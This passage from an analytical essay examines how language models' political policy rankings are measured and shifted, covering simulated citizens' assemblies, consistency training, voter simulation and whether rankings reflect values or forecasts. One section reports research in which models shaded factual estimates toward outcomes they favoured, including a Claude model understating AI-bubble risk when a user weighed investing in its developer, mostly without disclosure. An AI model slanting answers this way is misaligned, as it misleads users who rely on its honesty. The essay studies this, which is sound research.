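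Individual positions would be less precise. If a voter's position is the share of choices that go to the more left-wing policy, twenty answers give a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Ignoring this error would make the voters look more spread out than they are, and the models more moderate. Suppose that voters' true positions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that a model is 20 points to the left of their average. Only about 2% of voters are then further left than the model. With the error included, the standard deviation would appear to be about 15 points, and about 9% of voters would seem to be further left. The researchers should therefore estimate the true spread with a statistical model instead of counting how many voters' raw scores are further left.

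The researchers could also use the same interviews to measure how much the choice of population matters. They would only need to ask participants whether they use language models and check official records to see whether they are registered and voted. They could then reweight the answers to represent adults, registered voters, actual voters or users, and report the share of each group to the left of GPT-5.5. If the shares were 10%, 11%, 9% and 12%, the choice of group would hardly matter for that model, but if they ranged from 10% to 40%, every claim about its political lean would have to name the group.

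## Simulated citizens' assemblies as the standard

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen by lot, who study an issue together and recommend a policy. Ireland convened one in 2016. Its 99 members recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and voters lifted the constitutional ban a year later. Mazeika and colleagues propose such an assembly as the standard for a language model's utilities, and Phan and colleagues suggest it to future developers who want to change their models' policy preferences.

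Choosing members by lot is supposed to make the assembly representative, so that no party or company decides whose views count. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this reduces bias and polarization by design, and that assemblies tend to reach a balanced and ethically informed consensus. The argument for preferring an assembly to an opinion poll is that its members discuss the issue first. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) summarizes theories that people form more considered judgments after they have seen balanced information and heard opposing arguments. A poll records what people think without that preparation, and some of them may never have thought about the issue.

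An assembly also differs from a midpoint between parties. If the parties' politicians are split over a policy that 80% of voters want, the midpoint between them is indifference to the policy, while a representative group of citizens would presumably support it.

Real citizens' assemblies are too slow to rank 150 policies. The Irish one took about a year and a half to cover five topics, so Mazeika and colleagues simulated an assembly instead.

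### From census profiles to a training target

The researchers took 373 outcomes and drew 12,746 of the 69,378 possible pairs. They set a fifth of these aside for testing and trained on the other 10,196. The simulation had four steps for each question:

1. They drew six profiles from the 2023 American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau. A profile gives a person's age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state.
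2. They added a party to each profile at random, either Democrat or Republican with equal probability.
3. Llama 3.3 70B, the model that had also played the politicians, voted for one of the two outcomes as each of the six citizens.
4. The share of votes for the first outcome became the target probability p. Four votes out of six, for example, gave a target of 0.67.

They then fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to give the first answer with probability p. The cross-entropy loss measures how far it is from doing so:

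$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{utility}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-p\log P_\theta(o_1 \mid q) - (1-p)\log P_\theta(o_2 \mid q)\right]$$

θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, q is the question, o₁ and o₂ are the two answer letters, and 𝔼 is the average over the training questions. With a target of 0.67, the loss is 0.84 if the model gives the first letter a probability of 0.9, and 0.64, its minimum for this target, if the model gives it 0.67. The loss therefore penalizes a model for being more certain than the assembly, even if the model agrees with the majority.

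Training on this loss alone could damage the model's other abilities, so a second term keeps its internal workings close to those of the original:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{l}\left\lVert h^{l}_{\theta}(x) - h^{l}_{\theta_0}(x)\right\rVert^2\right]$$

Here x is a text from a general collection of instructions and replies, h is the list of numbers that layer l of the network computes for x, and θ₀ is the set of original parameters. Training minimizes the sum of the two losses.

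### What the 90.6% agreement shows

After retraining, the model agreed with the majority of the six citizens on 90.6% of the 2,550 test questions, up from 73.2%. It named the answer it ranked highest on 30.0% of open-ended questions, down from 36.6%, and Mazeika and colleagues describe this tendency as mostly preserved. The retrained model was also visibly closer to the centre of the political plot.

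Most of the outcomes in the test questions had probably appeared in training, although the questions themselves were new. If the researchers split the questions at random, each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions. The rise to 90.6% therefore shows that the model learned the assembly's ranking of these outcomes. It is much weaker evidence of how the model would rank an outcome that was not in its training questions.

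The political plot could provide that evidence because it uses the separate list of 150 policies. But the general outcomes also include some American policies, such as a national carbon tax, so the two lists may overlap.

Six votes are also a noisy measure of what the simulated public prefers. If 60% of all possible simulated citizens prefer an outcome, a group of six will have a majority for it 54% of the time, tie 28% of the time, and have a majority for the other outcome 18% of the time. The noise does little harm to the training, because each outcome appears in 55 questions, which together collect about 330 votes, and the errors mostly cancel. But it limits how high the test score can be. On a question that divides the citizens strictly by party, the majority depends on how many Democrats happen to be among the six, so no model can predict it better than a coin toss. If the researchers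 left out ties or broke them at random, a score of 90.6% means that at most about a fifth of the test questions can have divided the citizens this way.

Most of the test therefore covered outcomes on which simulated Democrats and Republicans did not simply oppose each other. This is unsurprising for a general list, but it makes the headline figure weak evidence about politics.

The move on the plot is more relevant, though almost any version of this assembly would have produced it. The plot's centre depends on Llama 3.3 70B's imitations of politicians from both parties, and the assembly's votes come from the same model's imitations of equal numbers of ordinary Democrats and Republicans. A model that learns to copy an even mixture of the two parties should end up between them. The plot confirms that the training worked, but it can't show whether the simulated assembly resembles the American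 public.

### Half Democrats, half Republicans

The census does not record party, so the researchers needed another source for it. Three recent polls suggest that an even split without independents poorly describes how Americans see themselves. The 2025 figures come from Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents*, and the 2026 figures come from the Pew Research Center and from *CNN poll* (Agiesta, 2026).

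| | Democrat | Republican | Independent or other | Democrat / Republican, with leaners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated assembly | 50% | 50% | 0% | – |
| Gallup, 2025 | 27% | 27% | 45% | 47% / 42% |
| Pew Research Center, 2026 | 29% | 28% | 44% | 47% / 43% |
| Agiesta (CNN), May 2026 | 27% | 26% | 47% | 39% / 37% |

The last column adds independents who lean towards a party to that party's total. Its Pew figures come from *Party Affiliation Fact Sheet (NPORS)* (Nadeem, 2026), which describes a survey of 5,511 adults. In all three polls, between 51% and 53% of people who identify with or lean towards either party are on the Democratic side. The even split therefore puts the target slightly too far to the right, but the difference hardly matters.

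Leaving out independents could matter more. Suppose that 90% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans prefer one policy to another, so that 55% of the simulated assembly would favour it. If 45% of the public were independents and 30% of them preferred it, only 44% of the public would favour it.

However, many independents lean towards a party and behave much like its partisans. According to the Pew Research Center, these leaners' views are much closer to those of the party they lean towards than to those of people who lean the other way. If leaners voted exactly like partisans, only the 10% in Gallup's data who lean neither way would be missing, and support in the example would be 54%. Real leaners are probably between these two cases. Leaving out independents could therefore reverse some close results but is unlikely to overturn the whole ranking.

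The researchers also assigned party without regard to the rest of the profile, so half of all young citizens in the assembly are Republicans. Among real registered voters under 45, Agiesta reports that 17% call themselves Republicans and 33% Democrats, so Republicans are only about a third of the young partisans. As a group, the simulated Republicans are therefore too young and the simulated Democrats too old. If Llama simulates younger people as more liberal, the Republicans' votes will be too liberal and the Democrats' too conservative. The assembly matches the census on age and every other recorded characteristic, but it doesn't reproduce how those characteristics are related to party.

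### Instructions about ideology

The prompt also included instructions for the simulated citizens on interpreting their party: Democrats were not to assume far-left ideologies, and Republicans were not to assume moderate ones. The first instruction moves Democrats towards the centre and the second moves Republicans away from it, so both move the target to the right. Because each party supplies half the votes, if the instructions moved the Democrats two units to the right on the politicians' axis and the Republicans four, the target would move three.

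The prompt's instruction is not symmetrical, because it excludes far-left Democrats and moderate Republicans. In Gallup's 2025 data, 77% of Republicans called themselves conservative and 20% moderate, so the instruction rules out about a fifth of the party. Among Democrats, 59% called themselves liberal, 32% moderate and 8% conservative, but these figures don't show how many are far left.

The researchers may have had a good reason for the lopsided instructions. If Llama imitates Republicans as too moderate and Democrats as too radical, the instructions could make both imitations more accurate. But checking this would require comparing the imitations with real members of each party, and Mazeika and colleagues don't report doing so.

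The correction could also easily overshoot on one side. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* tested seven open-weight models with 200,000 invented personas and added explicit political labels. Right-authoritarian labels moved every model in the intended direction and had larger effects than left-libertarian labels in most comparisons. Left-libertarian labels moved three of the four smallest models the wrong way on economics, though every model at least as large as Llama 3.3 moved as intended. These labels named an ideology to adopt, whereas the assembly's prompt named ones to avoid, so the result may not apply to the assembly. Still, given this result, it is risky to assume that two similar-looking instructions have effects of similar size.

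### Voting without deliberation

Each simulated citizen received a profile and a question, then voted without seeing any evidence, any arguments or the other five votes. Because the citizens never deliberated, Mazeika and colleagues' assembly is closer to an opinion poll of simulated partisans, and the main argument for preferring assemblies to polls, that members deliberate, doesn't apply to it.

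Adding a discussion would not obviously help. Jang and colleagues had groups of six simulated Koreans debate policy questions for three rounds, using six models that included GPT-6 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5. The participants answered each other's points, gave reasons for both sides, and changed position between 35% and 50% of the time. But when the researchers repeated the exercise with each participant seeing only its own earlier contributions, the groups in five of the six models ended with nearly the same balance of opinion as in the original debates.

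On six of seven questions, GPT-6 Sol's groups also ended close together whether they began unanimous for one side, unanimous for the other or evenly split. They ended on the side that most of the simulated citizens had chosen in the initial survey. If Llama behaves similarly, deliberation would move a simulated assembly towards Llama's own preferences, which could make it a worse standard than six separate votes.

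Jang and colleagues also compared simulated deliberation with a real case. In 2017, South Korea asked a panel of citizens whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. The researchers built 498 simulated participants per model from the records of real respondents, including their party. Among those who chose a side, 57.0% of the real panel wanted to resume construction at the start, 59.3% after studying the arguments and 59.2% after a three-day session. Support in the simulated panels ranged from 29% to 89% at the start, depending on the model, and from 31% to 49% at the end. All six simulated panels reached the opposite conclusion from the real one, even though every model correctly stated the real panel's recommendation when asked directly.

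The Korean discussions were much thinner than the real session, which had experts and moderators, but the result is still a problem for anyone who wants to use a simulated assembly as a standard. The real panel's figures are also a slight problem for the original proposal. They barely moved, so a good poll of the same people beforehand would have given almost the same balance between the two sides. But the percentages leave out the undecided, so they can't show whether deliberation helped people make up their minds.

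### How accurately models imitate voters

If the assembly is really a poll, its value depends on whether prompted models answer as real people would. The most encouraging evidence comes from elections. Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, gave four OpenAI models the profiles of 3,880 Czech adults and asked how each person had voted in 2021. They averaged each model's probabilities to estimate the parties' vote shares. The best models' estimates were off by about 2.5 percentage points on average, which was comparable to late polls by Czech agencies.

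But GPT-4.1 was off by only 0.5 points when the researchers asked it directly for the result. It had evidently learned the outcome from its training data, so the accuracy of the simulated vote is weak evidence that the model inferred votes from the profiles. The models did get some of the structure right, such as which parties draw on similar voters. Neruda and colleagues call elections an easy case because so many web articles discuss who votes for whom. They also cite earlier research in which simulated surveys were only 30–40% accurate for individuals.

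Answers to policy questions are harder to simulate. Jang and colleagues gave 640 simulated Korean citizens eight policy questions from national surveys, each with two possible answers. The simulated shares differed from the real ones by an average of 23 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. With GPT-6 Sol, the simulated groups differed in the same direction as the real groups in 49 of 110 comparisons and in the opposite direction in 51. Asked whether flexible work or higher parental-leave pay should come first, all the simulated citizens chose flexible work, compared with 61% of real respondents.

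With no profile, GPT-6 Sol's average error was 41 points. Adding sex, age, education and region reduced it to 30, but a full written biography brought no further improvement, with an error of 31. The mismatch also appeared in a test of American profiles against Pew surveys.

These profiles had no party label, so the results may make the American assembly look worse than it is. In the reactor experiment, where the profiles did include party, the models usually identified which of two groups was more in favour when the real groups differed clearly. Their estimates of the groups' levels of support were still off by 10 to 32 points on average.

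Across these errors, simulated people agree too much with their own group. Two Koreans of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of answers 4–8% of the time in the real surveys, but 46–47% of the time in the simulation. The simulated voters in Chile, France and Brazil also varied far less than the real ones.

In an assembly with equal numbers from each party, this uniformity can turn a majority into a tie. Suppose that 65% of real Democrats and 45% of real Republicans prefer a policy, so that 55% of an evenly split public does. If every simulated Democrat votes for it and every simulated Republican votes against it, the target is 50%. Training to that target would make the model indifferent to a policy that most people prefer. The simulated assembly would reproduce the midpoint between the parties, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

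### Consistency training as an alternative

Phan and colleagues moved a model's policy ranking towards the centre without any citizens, real or simulated. Their consistency training rewards a model for treating both political sides alike. It starts from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues, of which about 500 have a clear left and right side. Half of the 1,000 training prompts ask how good or bad a particular position or person is, and the reward depends on how directly the model helps. The other half ask the model to describe an issue. Their reward is a product:

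$$r = r_{\text{balance}} \times r_{\text{help}}$$

The first factor is 4 for a balanced answer, 2 for a mildly slanted one and 1 for a strongly slanted one. The second is 3 for a helpful answer, 1 for an evasive one and 0 for a useless one. A balanced and helpful answer therefore scores 12 points, a helpful one with a mild slant 6, a balanced but evasive one 4, and a helpful one with a strong slant 3.

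This training moved Qwen3-14B from −8.1 to −5.0, 38% of the way to zero. Unlike the assembly training, it included no forced choices.

However, this result comes from one training run on one model, with no control trained on 1,000 prompts about neutral subjects. Training may only have made the model less inclined to take strong stances. Its second coordinate moved away from zero, from −1.1 to −2.0, which is weak evidence against this explanation. A better test would be to compare the held-out accuracy of the model's utilities before and after training.

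Phan and colleagues don't present −5.0 as the right position for a model, since they think the midpoint on an issue need not be the consensus. Equal treatment can't identify a consensus because it works the same way whether the country is split in half or nine people in ten agree. It may be enough for developers who only want their model to describe political disputes fairly. But to make a model rank policies as the public would, developers would need to know what the public thinks.

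The 2025 method could supply that if real people replaced the simulated ones. Its training set contains 61,176 votes, and the survey of 3,000 adults outlined in the previous section would provide almost as many, from real partisans and independents who had received no instructions about ideology. The loss function would not need to change. The survey would lack the deliberation of a citizens' assembly, but a smaller group could deliberate on the policies that closely divided the public, and its votes could replace the survey's on those policies.

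## Whether a policy ranking expresses values, forecasts or answering habits

Retraining a model on citizens' votes can change which policies it chooses, but how much that matters depends on what the choices express. A model that picks a carbon tax over a fuel-tax cut may value a stable climate more than cheap fuel. It may instead value both equally and predict that the carbon tax would do more good. Or it may only have learned that people approve of that kind of answer, in which case the choice could be a habit with little influence on its other behavior. All three readings assume that the model has a single ranking of policies.

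### One ranking or several

The largest models Mazeika and colleagues tested chose in cycles in fewer than 1% of random trios, and the rankings Zhou and Ackerman fitted predicted about 92% of unseen choices between policies. Both results are evidence for a single ranking, but a model could do well on both measures while switching between two quite different rankings.

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions using a ranking that puts the climate first: a carbon tax, then clean-energy research, then a fuel-tax cut. It answers the other 40% using a ranking that puts household bills first: research, then the fuel-tax cut, then the carbon tax.

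| Pair | How often the first policy wins |
|---|---|
| Carbon tax against research | 60% |
| Research against fuel-tax cut | 100% |
| Carbon tax against fuel-tax cut | 60% |

These choices contain no cycle, and the climate ranking names the more frequent winner of every pair, so its accuracy would be 100%.

The exact shares reveal the switching. They break a rule called strong stochastic transitivity, which says that if x beats y and y beats z, each at least half the time, x must beat z at least as often as the larger of those two shares:

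$$p_{xz} \geq \max(p_{xy},\, p_{yz}) \quad \text{whenever} \quad p_{xy},\, p_{yz} \geq \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Any single ranking satisfies this rule if its random error is the same for every option. This is because the gap between x and z is at least as wide as either smaller gap, and a wider gap makes the choice more lopsided. In the example, the carbon tax should beat the fuel-tax cut 100% of the time, but it does so only 60% of the time.

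In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young measured such shortfalls in seven open-weight models. The models compared every pair from four sets of 50 items, with several wordings and in both orders. Depending on the set, they chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should sacrifice, the larger of two American cities or the isotope with the longer half-life. The shortfalls were larger than a single ranking with uniform random error could explain, even within a single wording and order. The excess was modest, averaging between almost nothing and nine percentage points depending on the model and the items.

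None of the items was a policy, so the result doesn't show that policy choices mix several rankings. It also doesn't rule out the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues used, because that model lets some options have wider bell curves than others. In the example, suppose the means are 0.6 for the carbon tax, 0.1 for research and 0 for the fuel-tax cut, with a variance of 4 for the carbon tax and almost none for the other two. The model then predicts that the carbon tax beats research about 60% of the time, research beats the fuel-tax cut about 100% of the time, and the carbon tax beats the fuel-tax cut about 62% of the time. It would fit almost perfectly, but it would represent two firm opinions about the carbon tax as one very uncertain opinion.

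Adding a fourth policy would expose the mistake. If both rankings put a stricter carbon tax just below the ordinary one, the switching model would choose the ordinary tax every time. But two wide, independent bell curves with similar means would predict a nearly even split. Policy lists contain many near-duplicates, so researchers could look for this misfit.

Bell curves of different widths also can't produce a true cycle, because the option with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues give an example of such a cycle from GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it usually sacrificed the old woman rather than the athlete.

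To explain such patterns, the researchers fitted a model in which each answer comes from one of up to five rankings. On the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from one for Google's Gemma 4 31B to almost five for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was about 2.6 for humans. The most common human ranking prioritized sparing children and pregnant women. Another, which accounted for about a quarter of human answers, prioritized sparing doctors and executives over them. Chawla and colleagues compare a language model to a parliament whose members hold different values.

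The factual questions suggest that some of the switching between rankings may come from patchy knowledge rather than different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third in size among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, and values presumably don't explain that difference. A model with patchy knowledge of what a policy does could likewise rank it inconsistently without having two political outlooks. Switching between rankings also can't explain all the inconsistency, because Gemma 4 31B broke the transitivity rule on the car dilemmas even though the fit found only one ranking there.

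The 2026 policy data can't settle the matter. Zhou and Ackerman elicited utilities at temperature zero, so the switching model in the example would choose the carbon tax every time, and the bills-first ranking would never appear. A proper test of policies would require repeated answers at a higher temperature. It would also require comparisons of all three pairs within sets of three policies, which the usual adaptive procedure rarely collects.

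If models do switch, their positions on a political plot could be misleading. A model that gave strongly Democratic answers 70% of the time and strongly Republican ones 30% of the time would be plotted between the parties even though it never gave a moderate answer. Each user sees one answer at a time, so two users could form opposite impressions of the same model.

Researchers can also change a model's ranking deliberately by assigning it a character, as with the simulated politicians. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* examines what stays the same across characters. The researchers trained a simple formula to predict two models' choices between tasks from their internal activity. The formula fitted to the ordinary assistant also predicted utilities for other characters, and pushing the activity in the direction it identified changed which task the model completed.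 The characters therefore seem to share some of the internal processes that produce preferences, even when their rankings differ. A published policy ranking describes only the default assistant, with no character assigned.

### Choices and effort

If a ranking is more than a way of answering A-or-B questions, it should show up elsewhere in the model's behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with questions that listed no options, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. The ranking evidently carries over to questions without listed options, though naming a painting is still only stating a preference.

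In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then perform them, so that the choices had a consequence. The models shared some preferences, such as technical work over real-estate work, and more capable models had stronger and more coherent ones. Preferences carry over less well to economic games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' choices in the final rounds of several games with predictions from preferences fitted to their answers outside the games. The discrepancy was most consistent for the model's own winnings, while for the other player's winnings and the environment it varied by game and model.

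Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model works harder for outcomes it prefers. The model entered a writing competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three judge models compared the two texts without seeing the outcomes. The researchers ran 8,400 comparisons, a quarter of them with policies as the outcomes.

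They also varied the prompt in other ways to check that the models could write better or worse texts and that the judges would notice. The table shows how often the judges chose the text from the condition named first, excluding ties.

| Task | Preferred outcome, against a dispreferred one | Plea for maximum effort, against none | "World-class" writer, against "skilled" | Harmful cause, against no cause |
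|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay | 50.2% | 84.0% | 74.4% | 40.8% |
| Grant abstract | 53.8% | 80.6% | 60.8% | 29.9% |
| Incident report | 52.7% | 80.7% | 55.1% | 46.9% |
| Translation | 47.9% | 61.8% | 54.4% | 44.4% |
| All tasks | 51.2% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 40.5% |

A plain request for effort made a large difference, but a preferred outcome made almost none. The 95% interval for preferred outcomes runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so a small effect is possible. The judges declared a tie in more than half of the comparisons, so any effect would be very small in practice. If a tie counts as half a win, the preferred side won about 50.6% of the time.

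The column for harmful causes covers those that the researchers thought the models had probably learned to avoid in training, such as developing bioweapons against particular ethnic groups. The models did write worse texts for these causes, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. So an outcome mentioned in the prompt can affect the quality of the work, at least when the outcome is bad enough.

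Something similar may happen with policies. When Zhou and Ackerman sorted the comparisons by the size of the utility gap, the 10% with the largest gaps had a win rate of 57.3%. In a post about the experiment, *do llms have desires*, the researchers say that this result comes entirely from the policy comparisons and seems to reflect worse work for disliked policies rather than better work for preferred ones. The result is suggestive but fragile, because the researchers looked at ten groups. With about 390 decided comparisons, a single group would land that far from 50% by chance about once in 240 tries, but at least one of ten groups would do so in about one study in 25. The policy comparisons as a whole showed no significant tendency for larger gaps to matter more.

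### Advice

Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested advice and effort in the same five models in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026). They asked each model which entity it preferred in every pair from a list of 72, then which of the two a user should donate to. The two rankings were nearly identical, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. When the models divided a hypothetical $100,000 among 36 of the entities, the correlations with their preferences were between 0.80 and 0.91.

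The first of these results comes from asking nearly the same question twice. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. But a user who asks a model where to donate is in much the same position as the researchers, and receives the model's preference as advice.

The models also refused more often to give advice about entities they ranked low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. Claude Opus 4.7's published policy position counts refusals as ties. If Claude mostly refuses when it would rank a policy low, and would rank the same right-wing policies low as other models do, its true position is probably further left than the published one.

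The models' effort again showed little connection to their preferences. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers on a reading test would earn donations for a particular entity. Two models scored higher for entities they preferred, but accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the most and least preferred. One model showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear relationship. On longer tasks that required tools, preference made no significant difference, though the experiment could have missed a small one.

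A model can give slanted advice about a policy it prefers even if it does not work harder for that policy. Developers train models to do every task well, so a model may have little extra effort to give. Zhou and Ackerman found that even a strong plea for effort did not raise scores on standard tests of mathematics, science and programming. But contested questions have no single right answer, so a preference can determine a model's advice without making the advice look worse.

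Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found in *Value Leakage* that preferences can affect even models' answers about facts. They asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes and mentioned a bet in which the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. In one example, the good cause would receive the donation if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million, then revised its figure to 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million. The summary of its reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest.

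The same effect appeared on a more realistic question. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would pop when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, its developer, than when the user was considering OpenAI. It mostly did not disclose this influence. GPT models showed no such bias towards their own developer.

Betley and colleagues note that many effects were small and that they developed most of the tests on Claude models, so the results shouldn't serve as a ranking of companies. The tests in the paper's main text weren't about politics. In an exploratory experiment, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, so the results on effort may not hold for every task.

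For policy rankings, the worrying results of the experiments on advice matter more than the reassuring results of the experiments on effort, because few people will offer a chatbot a policy outcome as a reward for good work and many will ask it what a policy such as a carbon tax would do.

### Values and forecasts

A ranking of policies combines two things that a ranking of paintings mostly doesn't. Let o be a possible result of a policy, P(o | policy) the probability the model gives to that result, and V(o) the value it places on it. If the model weighs results by their probabilities, the utility of the policy is

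$$U(\text{policy}) = \sum_o P(o \mid \text{policy})\,V(o)$$

The probabilities are forecasts and the V terms are values. A forced choice reveals only their combination. The table shows three hypothetical models considering a minimum-wage increase that would raise the pay of 15 million workers. Each model assigns a value of 1 to every million workers who get a raise.

| Model | Forecast of jobs lost | Value of a million lost jobs | Utility of the increase |
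|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 million | −10 | 15 − 5 = +10 |
| B | 2 million | −10 | 15 − 20 = −5 |
| C | 2 million | −5 | 15 − 10 = +5 |

Models A and B have the same values but rank the policy differently. Models A and C both favour it, although C predicts four times as many lost jobs as A. Calling A and C left-wing for the same reason would be a mistake, and new evidence about employment should change A's ranking more than C's.

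Some evidence suggests that language models' utilities include forecasts. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations, two endings and the chances of getting from one to the other. In larger models, the utilities of the starting situations more closely matched those of the endings they were likely to lead to. The match disappeared when the chances were unrealistic. The models therefore seem to value some situations as means to an end, and they could plausibly value policies in the same way.

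### Forty presidential actions

Researchers can ask models for their forecasts directly. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) had chatbots score 40 actions of the last four American administrations from −5 to +5, based on each action's net effect on the long-term flourishing of the American population over 50 years. Vasilyev instructed the chatbots to rely on evidence and not on political judgment. Mistral's chatbot, Gemini Flash and three configurations of Claude scored the list twice a day for 30 days before the 2026 midterm elections.

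| Administration | Number of actions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Obama | 10 | +2.65 |
| Biden | 9 | +2.04 |
| Trump, first term | 9 | −0.67 |
| Trump, second term | 12 | −2.95 |

All five configurations put the administrations in this order. When two of them scored the same action on the same day, they gave it opposite signs only about 4% of the time. Three of the five were Claude models, which makes the agreement a little less impressive.

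These scores resemble forecasts more than forced choices do. The scale fixes some of the value judgments by treating about 250,000 lives and about 2% of national income as equally large effects. But it also gives its highest and lowest scores to changes in core institutions, which people may judge as good or bad depending on their politics. The chatbots' scores for President Trump's reshaping of the federal judiciary ranged from −5 to +5.

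The choice of actions is a more serious problem. Vasilyev asked Claude Opus 5 for the 40 most consequential ones, and it was also one of the models that scored them. Its list for Obama leaves out the 2011 intervention in Libya, and its list for Trump's first term leaves out the First Step Act, a sentencing reform that passed with large majorities from both parties. Including them could have brought the averages closer together. Some descriptions also include an evaluation. The one for Obama's limits on power-plant emissions includes thousands of avoided deaths a year as a benefit, and the one for Trump's pandemic response begins with "downplaying of the virus".

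Every item named the administration, and Vasilyev did not test whether this affected the scores. Party names did affect some models in the European voting experiments. But party can't explain all the differences here, because Trump's two terms differ by 2.3 points, almost as much as the 2.7 points between Biden and Trump's first term.

The published data would allow a rough check by comparing similar actions under Trump and Biden. Trump signed the CARES Act, which provided $2.2 trillion in pandemic relief, and Biden signed the American Rescue Plan, which provided $1.9 trillion. Both presidents also had a part in the withdrawal from Afghanistan, Trump through an agreement with the Taliban and Biden by carrying it out. A consistent gap in Biden's favour within such pairs would suggest that the label affects the ranking. The actions within each pair are not identical, so a small gap would mean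 little.

Vasilyev leaves open why the scores for Trump's second term are so negative. Most of that term's actions date from 2025, so the chatbots had to predict nearly all of their effects. The chatbots were generally less confident about these actions than about Obama's, yet gave them the average score furthest from zero. The scores could be accurate, or they could reflect the tone of recent news coverage, and nobody can check a 50-year forecast today.

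The scores show that these models' forecasts favour the same side as most published policy rankings. We'd expect this if the forecasts produced the rankings, but also if a model's values slanted its forecasts, as they slanted the estimates of giraffe spots.

### Where the lean might come from

The likely causes of the lean would affect values and forecasts differently. Training text could affect both. If most articles about carbon taxes say that they work, a model will predict that they work, and it may also learn to admire them if most writers do.

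Training text can strongly change what a model treats as fact. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on invented documents about things that don't exist, such as fictitious companies. The average probability the model gave to these things being real rose from 25% to 95%. Ordinary web text is less consistent, but there is far more of it. However, the influence of training text could explain almost any lean. To test this explanation, researchers would have to measure which claims about particular policies appear in the training text and see whether they predict the ranking.

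Human feedback probably acts more on values. Developers often use people's ratings of replies to train a reward model, a program that scores new replies in the raters' place, and then train the language model to earn high scores. Suyash Fulay and colleagues found in 2024 that open-source reward models scored left-leaning statements higher, and that larger reward models leaned further left.

Feedback also teaches models to avoid harm, which could explain why the policies they rank lowest suggest a general aversion to coercion. Mazeika and colleagues separately found that larger models tend to give low utility to outcomes in which an AI gains power by force. But this aversion would not explain why some models rank the Green New Deal first.

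Training a model to be truthful would mainly affect its forecasts. Fulay and colleagues trained reward models only to tell true statements from false ones, using popular datasets of factual claims. The models also came to favour left-leaning political statements. The effect was strongest on climate, energy and labour unions, and weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

Truthfulness training may move models left on some subjects because the evidence on those subjects favours the left. The pattern across subjects gives this reading some support, since disputes about climate policy depend heavily on facts. Another reading is that the statements labelled true in the collections happen to be worded the way left-leaning writers express themselves. Neither reading explains why most of Zhou and Ackerman's models ranked a broader death penalty so low, because truthfulness training had little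 effect on that subject or moved models right. Feedback against harm is a better explanation for that ranking.

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* goes further and argues that training a model to be harmless and honest must make it lean left, because avoiding harm and respecting evidence are themselves left-wing principles. This claim seems too strong. Opponents of abortion also appeal to preventing harm, so the result depends on whose harm the model is trained to prevent. Grok 4.3 is also a counterexample, unless its developer did not try to train it to be harmless and honest.

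If truthfulness is the cause, meaning that models favour left-wing policies because their forecasts are accurate, their errors should not favour either side. The other explanations don't predict this. Researchers could ask models for predictions about policies that are about to take effect, such as state minimum-wage increases, and compare them with the results a year or two later. If the models overestimated the benefits of left-wing policies more often than those of right-wing ones, that would count against the truthfulness explanation.

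Researchers could also find out when in training the lean appears. Nutter and colleagues used versions of OLMo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, from before and after each stage of its later training. A policy ranking from each version would show whether the lean was already present after pre-training or appeared during later training on example replies, on ratings or by reinforcement learning. A base model may not follow the instruction to answer "A" or "B", but researchers can read the probabilities it assigns to the two letters.

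### A test that separates values from forecasts

The simplest test would put the forecast in the question. Instead of comparing a carbon tax with a border wall, a model would compare a carbon tax that costs 100,000 jobs and leaves prices unchanged with a border wall that has the same effects. The researchers would vary these effects at random, independently of the policy, and fit

$$u = a_{\text{policy}} + \sum_k b_k\,e_k$$

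Here eₖ is the stated size of effect k, bₖ is the value the model places on it, and a is the utility the policy adds when the stated effects are equal. Suppose the carbon tax's utility is 2.0 units above the wall's when the question gives only their names, and 0.5 units above it when the stated effects are identical. Then three quarters of the original gap came from the model's forecasts of the policies' effects. Utilities have no fixed unit, so both versions would need to include the same neutral outcomes, such as sums of public money, to put their utilities on a common scale.

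The remaining 0.5 could be a value, such as a belief that people should be free to move, or a habit attached to familiar words. Replacing "carbon tax" with "a fee on each ton of carbon dioxide" would help distinguish them, because the new wording might disrupt a habit but should not change a value.

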